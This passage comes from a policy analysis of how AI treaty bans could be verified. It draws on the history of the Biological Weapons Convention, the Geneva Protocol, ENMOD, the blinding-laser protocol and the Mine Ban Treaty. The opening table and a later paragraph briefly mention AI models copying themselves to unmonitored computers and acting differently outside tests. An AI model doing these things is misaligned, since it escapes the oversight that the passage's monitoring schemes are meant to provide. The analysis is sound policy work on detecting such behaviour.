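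A right to inspect is also of little use if nobody exercises it. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility, which the inspected state cannot refuse, but that no state has ever requested one.

### Which bans can inspectors check?

The table matches the methods to prohibitions. Neither Baker and colleagues nor Scher sorts methods by prohibition, so the matches are inferences from what each method can detect.

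| Prohibition | Evidence of a violation | Most useful methods | Main gap | What is mostly missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute limit | Chips, buildings, power use, sales records | Chip registers, inspectors on site, sensors, repeated samples of training | Hidden clusters of about 1,000 chips or fewer | Access; engineering for less intrusive checks |
| Models able to help with weapons or cyberattacks | Little until someone tests the model | Confidential tests on jointly guarded computers | A failed test does not prove that the model is harmless | Science |
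| Self-replication without approval | Copies on other computers, network traffic | Chips and network taps that keep a model on approved hardware | Copies on unmonitored computers | Engineering and access |
| Banned AI research, including self-improvement | Code, notes, small experiments, people who know | Whistleblowers, interviews, code review, review of large training runs | Experiments on a few chips, and AI systems that replace researchers | Access; no known way to find tiny clusters |
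| Undisclosed impersonation | Conversations with users | Test conversations | Private systems, and providers that recognise inspectors | Very little for public products |
| Covert manipulation or cyber operations | Messages or attacks that are hard to trace | Intelligence, whistleblowers, screening on known chips | Operations that need few chips | Access and science |
| Future use of powerful AI against other states | None yet | Costly signals, foreclosure guarantees | Intentions can change | A credible commitment |

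A limit on large training runs is much easier to check than most other limits, because a violation requires thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, but none of the six proposals examined earlier sets one. Such a limit could reduce the number of dangerous models, but inspectors could not use it to determine whether a legal model helps with weapons or deceives its users.

A ban that is easy to define can still be hard to verify. The ban on offensive cyber agents was one of the easier proposals to define, but an inspector cannot test a model that a military keeps secret. The ban on undisclosed impersonation is relatively easy to define and verify, at least for public products, and negotiators could have included it in a treaty without waiting for new monitoring technology.

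### Science, engineering and access

Most of the unsolved scientific problems concern the models. Nobody can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or be sure that it behaves the same way outside a test. There is also no reliable way to find every small computing cluster, and no complete method for detecting fake training records. More inspectors would not solve these problems, and more money would not guarantee solutions by any particular date.

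The engineering tasks are clearer. Companies would have to design secure chips, network taps, sensors and tamper-proof cases, and hostile experts would have to try to break them before mass production. Scher said in June 2026 that checks on chip use still needed significant research and development.

Little money had gone into chip-based verification. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of verification hardware, and an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for a broader group of chip-based methods. Even at the top of that range, the two sums together would buy only about 470 H100s. Governments may have funded other work in secret, but the publicly known sums are tiny for a technology that might have to monitor millions of chips. The lack of ready equipment in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to build.

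With existing technology, governments could register large clusters, open their sales records, protect whistleblowers and let foreign inspectors into data centres. These measures need only permission. The United States has kept resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, although they work for its own government.

Inspectors' access and secure chips can partly substitute for each other. A treaty could limit large training runs without waiting for secure chips if inspectors were on site and had full access to the code. Secure chips would reduce the number of inspectors needed and the secrets exposed to them. China's reported objection to opening model weights is partly a refusal of access and partly an engineering problem, because a jointly guarded computer that released only a pass or fail result might satisfy it. Baker and colleagues say such computers still have to be built.

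## The Biological Weapons Convention without verification

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention, although none of them could check whether the others obeyed it. The treaty now has 189 parties and still has no inspectors, so governments will sometimes accept a binding ban without verification. But the Soviet Union secretly violated the treaty on a huge scale until the country collapsed, so it is unclear how much an unverified ban on AI would achieve.

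### From the British proposal to a treaty

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it let states develop and stockpile them, and several reserved the right to use them in retaliation. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons at the disarmament conference in Geneva. Armies had used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, and the major powers still kept stocks of it, so a chemical ban looked much further off.

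The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries wanted one treaty to cover both biological and chemical weapons. They feared that separate treaties would make chemical weapons look acceptable and reduce the pressure to abolish them.

Britain's draft treaty of July 1969 included an investigation clause. A state that believed someone had attacked it with germs could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate and report to the Security Council, while complaints about secret production would go straight to the Council. Britain did not propose routine inspections. Its representatives explained that verification in the usual sense was impossible, because the germs needed for weapons and for medicine are mostly the same, and a state could make a militarily useful amount in a building the size of a large garage.

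On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, which cost about $300 million a year. He kept only defensive research and supported the British plan for a separate treaty on biological weapons, while the United States kept its chemical weapons.

In March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies dropped their demand for a joint treaty and proposed a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. Soviet motives are still uncertain. The Soviet Union may have wanted an easy success while the harder talks on nuclear missiles continued, and a treaty without inspectors posed little risk to its own programme.

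The two superpowers then negotiated a common text and submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971. The drafts left out the Secretary-General's investigations. They also left out an explicit ban on use, because the Geneva Protocol already covered it. To satisfy the countries that had wanted a joint treaty, the final text committed its parties to continue talks on chemical weapons. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975.

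### Why they accepted a ban they could not check

American officials thought they were giving up very little by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon said in his 1969 statement that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Germs take days to make soldiers ill, depend on the wind and can infect the attacker's own side. The United States could also deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons. Officials worried more that germ weapons were cheap, and that poorer countries would learn from further American research how to threaten American cities.

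Fred Iklé, who headed the US arms-control agency, told senators in December 1974 that compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention would be hard to verify but that the weapons were of doubtful military use. Around the time of the signing, the White House taping system recorded President Nixon telling his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that the treaty didn't mean anything.

The best evidence that military value decided the matter is that the same governments, at the same conference, accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspectors but refused one on chemical weapons. American diplomats insisted on verification for chemical weapons, arguing that they had proved useful in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an inspectorate, followed only in 1993.

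The United States also faced an easier choice than the one in the earlier calculation, where a state compared signing with an open race, worth *P*. It had already given up its weapons, so without a treaty it would hold back alone while others did as they liked, which is worth about *S*. Signing was worth

(1 − *q*)*R* + *qS*,

which is greater than *S* whenever *q*, the chance of unseen cheating, is below 100%. Even officials who expected the Soviet Union to cheat could see a small gain in a treaty that might restrain others. The main cost was that the United States would find it harder to restart its programme later, and it did not expect to want to.

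If Britain and the United States had insisted on inspections, there would probably have been no treaty. The Soviet Union regarded foreign inspections on its territory as spying and did not accept them in arms control until the late 1980s.

None of this explains why the Soviet Union signed. It had kept its programme, and its later actions show that it valued biological weapons far more than the United States did.

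### A ban by purpose

Article I forbids the parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins if the kind or the amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The article doesn't list germs or set maximum amounts. It bans items according to the purpose they serve, a rule called the general-purpose criterion.

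A laboratory may keep a few grams of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine. If it grows a tonne, no vaccine project can justify the amount, and the laboratory's government is in breach of the Convention.

The convention's wording has lasted well because it doesn't depend on the technology of 1972. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, reports that American researchers used AI in August 2026 to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. The convention covers these viruses without amendment. They are legal because they serve a medical purpose, but a virus designed the same way to kill people would be illegal. A list of dangerous germs would have needed constant updating, and Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, argue that such lists now give false security because scientists can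 turn seemingly harmless organisms into deadly ones.

Purpose is hard to prove, and governments can disagree about it even when they know all the facts. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how an attack might work. American officials called this defensive research. But Article I's ban on delivery equipment designed for hostile use has no exception for protective purposes, and some people inside the US government doubted that the project was legal.

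The criterion also leaves open what counts as a biological weapon. Zakaria and Naik ask whether the convention covers devices that read and alter brain activity, which NATO has discussed as tools of "cognitive warfare". Such devices may serve a hostile purpose without using any germ or toxin.

The convention has only weak procedures for dealing with suspected violations. Article V commits the parties to consult each other about problems. Under Article VI a state can complain to the Security Council, and all parties must cooperate if the Council investigates. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct.

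States have rarely used Article V or Article VI formally. In 1997 Cuba called a consultative meeting to accuse the United States of spreading a crop pest, and the meeting reached no firm conclusion. In 2022 Russia called another over its debunked claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and then made the only Article VI complaint so far. The Security Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation, with only Russia and China voting in favour.

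### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

Around 1973, soon after signing the convention, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that made drugs and vaccines as cover for weapons work. The programme, which also included the military's own laboratories, eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

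In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, the United States asked for an explanation and got the same answer. It never complained formally to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Outsiders could not settle the question from a distance. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up biological weapons, thought in the 1980s that the meat story was plausible. Investigators could not get to the site until the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 1992, 13 years after the outbreak, Meselson led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which meat could not explain.

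Defectors revealed much more than diplomacy had. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's scale. In 1992 President Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme had continued despite the convention, ordered it closed and acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but disputes over access ended the visits within a few years. Western inspectors never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories, and the United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme.

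The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and the convention failed to stop it. The lack of inspectors may even have helped keep it going. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's renunciation was a trick. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and concluded that the Americans really had stopped. Earlier visits might have removed one Soviet reason for cheating, though the leadership may have believed in a secret American programme mainly because the belief was convenient.

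Inspectors would not necessarily have caught a violation quickly. Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. UN inspectors, who had much broader powers than a country would normally accept in a treaty, then took until 1995 to get Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons.

The United States did not restart its own programme or leave the convention after learning about the Soviet one. If American officials had thought germ weapons could decide a war, they would probably have reacted differently. No state today claims to have biological weapons or defends their use. This is some evidence that the ban has influenced governments, but many may never have wanted the weapons.

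### The rejected protocol

In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was scientifically possible. The experts examined 21 measures in 1992 and 1993. Some could be used from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications and satellite images, and others required visits, such as interviewing staff, taking samples and installing instruments. They assessed whether each measure could distinguish prohibited work from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would expose commercial secrets.

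They concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the convention by making compliance more transparent. This was a much weaker claim than saying that inspectors could reliably detect violations.

Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995 and ran for 24 sessions. By March 2001 the chairman had produced a 210-page draft. Under the draft, states would declare their most relevant biological sites, a new organisation would visit those sites regularly, and inspectors could investigate suspicious places. Governments still disagreed about the visits and about export controls, which some developing countries wanted to loosen.

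On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, said it would not improve confidence that states were complying, would do little to deter cheats, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

Inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive. An inspector visiting a declared vaccine factory might learn a valuable production method while a weapons laboratory in an undeclared building went unnoticed. The United States had more to expose than most countries because it had a large biotechnology industry and a secretive biodefence programme. Supporters of the protocol, including Meselson, replied that regular visits would make it harder for a state to hide weapons work in a civilian factory, so a cheating state would have to build separate secret sites and run a greater risk of discovery.

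The technical objection was reasonable but probably wasn't the only reason for the refusal. The US government rejected both the chairman's draft and the whole approach, and did not say what kind of inspections it would accept. In December 2001 it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. If it had worried only about missed violations, it would have had more reason to ask for stronger inspections, which American companies and defence laboratories would have liked even less.

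The difficulty of checking biological work was an argument for signing a treaty without inspectors in 1971 and an argument against adding inspectors in 2001. That difficulty had not changed much, so it cannot explain both decisions on its own.

### The 2025 proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". At the Security Council the next day, Kratsios rejected international control of AI. Trump's government refused a treaty on AI, but his offer suggests that it did not object to every form of international verification.

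In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) calls the convention a "gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings" and notes that American officials had been lukewarm about binding verification for decades. Russia called Trump's idea "brilliant". Fluegel thinks diplomats should have cared less about the technical details and used the rare political opening, for instance to get American help for poorer countries that struggle to report on their laboratories.

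Little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post by an expert who had attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no policy paper accompanied it. At a lunchtime event held by American officials in Geneva on 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed ways AI could help, such as filling in the convention's reporting forms, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end, without linking it to AI, and the American speakers avoided questions about how such a system would work.

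AI could probably help analysts search publications, trade data and outbreak reports for signs of a weapons programme. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a paper from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, calls ideas for using AI this way "largely untested" and in some cases politically contentious.

If few laboratories work secretly on weapons, most of the alarms raised by an AI system could be false. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 laboratories are guilty, and the system catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It will flag nine guilty laboratories and about 100 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in twelve will be correct. Someone then has to visit the flagged sites to tell them apart, and the United States rejected a system of visits in 2001. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, similarly argues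 that AI can add to declarations, consultations and on-site checks but cannot replace them or the political will behind them.

The parties have been discussing broader reforms in a working group that their 2022 review conference created. Its seven topics include compliance and verification, but Zakaria and Naik say there is no generally agreed understanding of what verification would mean under the convention. They propose a continuing process that grades each state's compliance instead of giving a yes or no. A state with poor safety rules might just lack money, and a pass-or-fail judgment would not distinguish it from a state that was hiding a weapons programme.

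The Trench reports that one draft of the working group's conclusions proposed another group to develop compliance and verification measures, including possible legally binding ones. The working group failed to finish in December 2025 and scheduled three more weeks of talks for 2026. At the annual meeting of the parties that same month, Russia blocked the agenda, despite its praise for Trump's idea.

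Progress in 2026 was slow. According to CBW Events (2026), a project that reports on the meetings, the group had spent 50 working days on substance before the August session and had 10 left. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that states made some progress in August on a system for reviewing new science but remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. CBW Events also records that the session ended on 21 August with only a procedural report, and that the convention's staff circulated a seventh revision of the draft conclusions six days later. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the tenth session, the last before the group reports to a review conference in 2027, for 7–11 December 2026. Even if that session succeeded completely, the group would only make recommendations and would not establish an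 inspectorate.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

Biology and AI are hard to inspect for a similar reason, which is that the same equipment serves good and bad purposes. Lewis notes that early efforts to control biological weapons considered restricting breweries, since brewing equipment can also grow germs. He adds that the United States bombed a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory in 1998 because satellite images and soil samples seemed to show weapons production. The suspected product was an ingredient of nerve gas, not germs, but the difficulty is the same. Inspectors looking at an AI data centre from outside would also have trouble telling what it was used for.

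In both biology and AI, governments can also cite their companies' trade secrets as a reason to refuse inspectors. The fear of exposing drug companies' methods helped defeat the 2001 protocol, and AI companies have at least as much reason to protect their model weights.

A limit on the largest AI training runs would be easier to verify than the ban on biological weapons, because a state can hide a dangerous germ culture in a garage but would struggle to hide the chips those runs need. However, the use of a finished model might be as hard to detect as a small laboratory.

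A purpose-based rule would suit some AI red lines well. A treaty could ban using AI "to develop biological weapons" without listing models or setting compute thresholds. Lewis recalls that in conventional arms talks, China used to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own. A purpose-based ban has no numerical threshold that a country could set in its own favor in this way.

The Biological Weapons Convention already bans much of what a red line on AI and biological weapons would cover. A state that develops a biological weapon breaches Article I whether or not it uses AI. Article III forbids the parties to help anyone else get such weapons, and Article IV requires them to prohibit the banned activities on their territory. The convention does not specify how carefully a government must supervise an AI company whose model might help a terrorist. Lewis, who regards calls for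 a new agreement on AI and biological weapons as disconnected from reality, would start by asking what needs to be added to existing agreements.

A ban based on purpose is much less useful against AI systems that act on their own. If a model copies itself to outside computers without permission, its developer may have had no hostile purpose. A rule against such behaviour has to specify the prohibited event or the required safeguards, regardless of intent. The biological convention has a similar gap, since it bans weapons but sets no safety standards for legitimate laboratories that might release a dangerous germ by accident.

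The politics have also changed since 1969. Lewis argues that agreement on AI requires a small number of negotiators and a shared sense of danger like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis created between Washington and Moscow. The biological convention supports his point about the number of negotiators, because the superpowers settled the final text largely between themselves. But one of them had already given up the weapons by then. No leading AI power has similarly renounced a major AI capability, so an AI treaty would have to create restraint that was already partly in place before the biological convention was signed in 1972.

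The analogy is weakest on military value. Lewis says that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use. His claim that almost nobody has used them is overstated, since Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War and anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. Still, the American generals of 1969 had few plans that depended on germs. AI can help armed forces find targets, steer drones and break into enemy networks without the risk of infecting their own troops. The Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (WFTV, 2026) says that Russia, the United States and other leading developers of AI weapons want more freedom to build them. These governments would regard an undetected violation as much more dangerous than American officials did in 1972.

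Missing verification would be a worse problem for an AI treaty. The Soviet Union broke the convention because it thought biological weapons were worth having, and the United States still kept to the ban because it could rely on its nuclear weapons. If a rival secretly broke a ban on advanced AI and gained a decisive lead, other countries might have no comparable substitute. They could not wait 13 years for proof, as happened after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

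The two cases differ even more in commercial value. Nobody sold biological weapons in 1972, and the convention left the vaccine and drug industries free to use nearly all their methods. Its parties also agreed to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. AI companies, however, often sell the same general-purpose models that a capability ban would restrict. A limit on the strongest models would directly reduce their legitimate business, even if no customer misused the models.

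Both kinds of value vary between red lines. Governments and companies would lose very little from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, so they might accept one without inspectors, much as governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. They could lose far more from a ban on deploying any model able to help with such weapons, because a model with that ability may also be very good at designing drugs.

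## Other weapons bans agreed without inspections

Besides the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, governments agreed on at least four other weapons bans without an inspectorate between 1925 and 1997, covering poison gas, environmental warfare, blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines. Most governments that joined either had little use for the banned weapon or kept a stock of it in case an enemy broke the ban first.

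### Poison gas and the threat of retaliation

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of bacteriological methods. It entered into force in 1928 and has 146 parties. The text defines none of its terms and provides for no reports, complaints or inspections.

The Geneva Protocol's missing definitions caused a long argument over whether it covered tear gas and herbicides, which the United States used in Vietnam. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that it covered both. The United States, which had signed the protocol in 1925 but not ratified it, disagreed. It ratified the protocol in 1975 without giving up its interpretation.

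France, Britain, the Soviet Union and many others joined the protocol with two reservations. It would bind them only towards other parties, and it would stop binding them towards any enemy that used the banned weapons first, or whose allies did. These reservations turned a ban on use into a ban on first use. Governments could still make gas, and each side complied mainly because the other had a stockpile.

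Let *g* be what a government gains by using gas first, *h* what it loses if the enemy replies in kind, and *a* the chance that the enemy can and will reply. Using gas first is a bad bet if

*g* < *a* × *h*.

If an army would gain 3 units by using gas and lose 10 if the enemy retaliated, the threat of retaliation deters it when the chance of retaliation is above 30%. This doesn't depend on inspectors, because an army attacked with gas usually knows it.

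The Second World War in Europe fits this account. Germany and the Allies had large stocks of gas, but neither side used it against the other's armies. Germany also had nerve agents, which the Allies lacked, but German experts wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. In December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying mustard gas bombs for possible retaliation. Generals on both sides also doubted that gas would help in a fast-moving war, so fear of retaliation may not be the only reason they didn't use it.

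The main violations also fit, since the attackers chose victims who could not retaliate in kind. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, although both countries had joined the protocol. Japan used gas and plague in China, but it had signed the protocol without ratifying it, so it was not strictly bound. Egypt, a party, used gas in Yemen in the 1960s. Iraq, also a party, used gas against Iran from 1983 to 1988 and killed thousands of Kurds with it at Halabja in March 1988.

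In Iraq's case, the UN did verify that chemical weapons had been used. Its specialists confirmed in 1984 that they were being used against Iranian troops, and in 1986 the Security Council blamed Iraq by name. Resolution 620, adopted after the ceasefire of August 1988, condemned the use of these weapons and encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate future allegations, but imposed no penalty. Other governments knew what Iraq was doing, and several went on supporting it because they did not want Iran to win.

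### Weather as a weapon

From 1967 to 1972 the United States secretly seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos, hoping extra rain would make the roads impassable. Nobody could show how much extra rain had fallen. In July 1972 the United States renounced the hostile use of climate modification, and then negotiated a treaty with the Soviet Union.

The Environmental Modification Convention, known as ENMOD, opened for signature in 1977. Its parties promise not to make hostile use against one another of techniques that manipulate natural processes, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators recorded what these words meant in separate understandings, which they sent to the General Assembly with the draft:

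- **Widespread:** covering an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- **Long-lasting:** continuing for months, or about a season.
- **Severe:** seriously or significantly disrupting or harming human life, natural and economic resources, or other assets.

Meeting any one of the three thresholds is enough to break the treaty. An army that flooded 400 square kilometres of enemy farmland by seeding clouds for a week would break it even if the water drained away within days. Turning one small valley to mud without hurting anyone probably would not. Mexico and other critics objected that the thresholds seemed to permit environmental warfare on a smaller scale.

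A party that suspects a breach can ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a committee of experts, which must meet within a month. Any party may send an expert. The committee reports on the facts, but it may not vote on matters of substance, so it cannot find a party guilty. The complaining party can then go to the Security Council, where it faces the same vetoes as under the Biological Weapons Convention.

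No government has used this procedure. When Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, the smoke probably met at least one of the thresholds, but Iraq had signed ENMOD without ratifying it. Lawyers also disagreed over whether burning oil counts as manipulating a natural process.

The main powers gave up very little by agreeing to the ban. American officials said at the time that environmental modification played no major role in military planning, and they wanted to ban it before it did. ENMOD has only 78 parties, and fewer than ten showed interest when the UN asked them in 2013 whether they wanted another review conference. No party is known to have broken it, but it's doubtful that any had a weapon useful enough to justify doing so.

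### Blinding lasers

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is part of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus. It bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It also bans parties from transferring such weapons to anyone, but not from developing, making or storing them.

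The protocol defines permanent blindness as irreversible loss of sight to below 20/200 in both eyes, which means seeing less at 20 feet than a healthy eye sees at 200 feet. A doctor can measure this, but what a weapon's designers intended is harder to establish, and the protocol has no inspectors or complaints procedure of its own to find out.

Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding lasers in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. The American military resisted a ban until 1995, when the Pentagon adopted its own policy against lasers designed to blind. By then the draft ban let armies keep nearly everything they wanted. Rangefinders, target designators and lasers that attack optical equipment remain legal, even if they sometimes blind a person by accident. Lasers that dazzle people temporarily are also legal.

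China developed a portable laser, the ZM-87, that could blind people. Its manufacturer reportedly built about 22 before production stopped in 2000, two years after China joined the protocol, and building them was legal throughout. There have been a few allegations of use since, but nobody has shown that a party used a banned laser in battle. Armies may have had little wish to use one anyway, because soldiers have cheaper ways to disable an enemy and blinding large numbers of young men would be hard to defend at home.

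### Landmines and the first withdrawals

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty goes much further than the other three. Its parties may not use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, and they must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. The treaty defines an antipersonnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" (*Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, copy from UNMAS, the UN's mine-clearance service). The definition covers new types of mine without amendment, including those that drones drop.

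Verification nearly split the governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines. They met in Bonn in April 1997 to discuss it. Casey-Maslen (2010), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, describes two camps. One thought the treaty would be ineffective without detailed verification. The other saw it as a humanitarian agreement, for which a clear prohibition mattered more.

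The result was closer to what the second camp wanted. Each party reports every year on its stocks, minefields and destruction programmes. If another party has doubts, it can request clarification, which is due within 28 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a majority of the parties voting can send up to nine experts for up to 14 days. The treaty's text therefore allows inspections, but it doesn't provide for routine ones, and the host may restrict access to protect sensitive equipment.

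The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a private group, does much of the monitoring. Its yearly *Landmine Monitor* compares official reports with evidence from the field. The parties also have a compliance committee, which according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2025) works through "cooperative dialogue". In March 2025 the committee wrote to all the parties to remind them of the importance of reporting.

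Countries that valued mines mostly stayed out of the Ottawa landmine treaty. Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, written in 1997, lists the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas among the likely absentees, and notes that many of the main producers considered mines an essential defensive weapon. The United States asked for an exemption for Korea, stronger transparency measures and a looser definition that would have left three of its anti-tank systems outside the ban, but the argument in the final days was over which mines it could keep. The other governments refused to weaken the ban, and the American delegation withdrew its proposals.

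The mine ban treaty achieved a lot in the countries that joined. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and that 32 have cleared all their known minefields. Of the 162 parties, 157 say they have no stockpile. Human Rights Watch helped to found the campaign for the ban, so it has an interest in the treaty's success, but it also publicises the failures. Its *statement on compliance to the mine ban treaty intersessional meeting* (2026) reports that Greece and Ukraine still had stocks in 2026, although their deadlines for destroying them passed in 2008 and 2010.

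The first withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, and each left six months later. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that they cited the "security situation in our region". Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

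Better verification would not have kept these five countries in the treaty. They left because they had come to think they were more likely to need mines against Russia, which had never joined and used mines openly. They did not accuse other parties of hiding mines. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when an invasion seemed unlikely.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend" the treaty instead. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* records that the other parties rejected this. Ukraine has since produced and used antipersonnel mines, some of them 3D-printed. Outsiders detected the new use without inspectors. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) cites photos and videos on social media as evidence of it. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch asked the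 parties to request that Ukraine investigate itself, which shows how little they could do to a government fighting for its survival.

### Six bans compared

The table adds the two unverified treaties discussed earlier.

| Treaty | What it bans | How parties judge compliance | Value of the weapon to the main powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use of chemical and biological weapons in war | No procedure in the text; UN investigations since the 1980s | High at first, but they kept their stocks | Mostly held between armed rivals; Italy, Egypt and Iraq broke it against weaker enemies |
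| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Placing nuclear weapons in orbit | No right to inspect satellites | Low, because missiles on the ground worked better | No confirmed breach |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making and keeping biological weapons | Consultation; complaint to the Security Council | Low for the United States, high for the Soviet Union | A huge secret Soviet programme |
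| ENMOD, 1977 | Hostile environmental modification above set thresholds | Expert committee; complaint to the Security Council | Very low | No complaint and no known breach |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind | No procedure in the protocol | Low, because other military lasers stayed legal | No confirmed use by a party |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines | Yearly self-reports; possible fact-finding missions | High for many that stayed out, lower for most that joined | Over 55 million mines destroyed; five withdrawals; open breach by Ukraine |

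### The selection problem

The six treaties show that a binding ban does not always need inspections. An AI treaty might still need them, because governments may have left inspections out only where little was at stake.

Looking only at weapons bans that were agreed without inspections can make inspections seem unimportant, because failed proposals leave no treaty and are easy to overlook. Suppose diplomats propose 20 bans without inspections, ten on weapons that armies hardly want and ten on weapons they value highly. Governments accept eight of the first ten and one of the second. Someone who later studies the nine resulting treaties may decide that inspections don't matter, even though nine of the ten proposed bans on highly valued weapons failed.

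Governments did require verification when they were limiting weapons they expected to matter in a war, such as missiles, tanks and gas. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear arms control agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in the rest of post-war arms control and nonproliferation, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the now-abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The paper concludes that verification "seems necessary" for enforceable AI agreements, although it looks mainly at AI development that needs very large numbers of chips.

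Military value may not explain the whole pattern. Inspectors can count missiles and tanks much more easily than they can find germs in a refrigerator, so negotiators may sometimes have left out inspections because these would have achieved little. Six cases are too few to separate the two explanations, and both are probably partly right.

The great powers have accepted an unverified limit on weapons they valued at least once. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, then the most important weapons at sea, without any right to inspect each other's shipyards. Battleships take years to build and are very hard to hide, so the five countries could rely largely on naval attachés and spies. Some governments cheated on the size of their ships, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Still, the limits on battleships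 lasted well over a decade, so even limits on important weapons can work without inspections if the weapons are visible enough. The largest AI data centres are also visible to some extent, but outsiders cannot see the software inside them.

Finland and Poland accepted the Mine Ban Treaty for more than a decade without routine inspections, although they later decided mines were useful enough to leave it. One reason they could accept it is that they could recover if a rival cheated. A country that faces mines can buy or make its own within a few years, and has other weapons in the meantime. In the earlier calculation, this puts *S*, the value of holding back while a rival cheats, close to *P*, the value of an open race. With values of 10 for mutual restraint, 6 for *P* and 5.5 for *S*, signing is the better choice as long as the chance of cheating is below 89%. If a secret lead in AI would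 be decisive, *S* is far lower, and the mine treaty is weak evidence of what governments would accept for AI.

### Which breaches are visible

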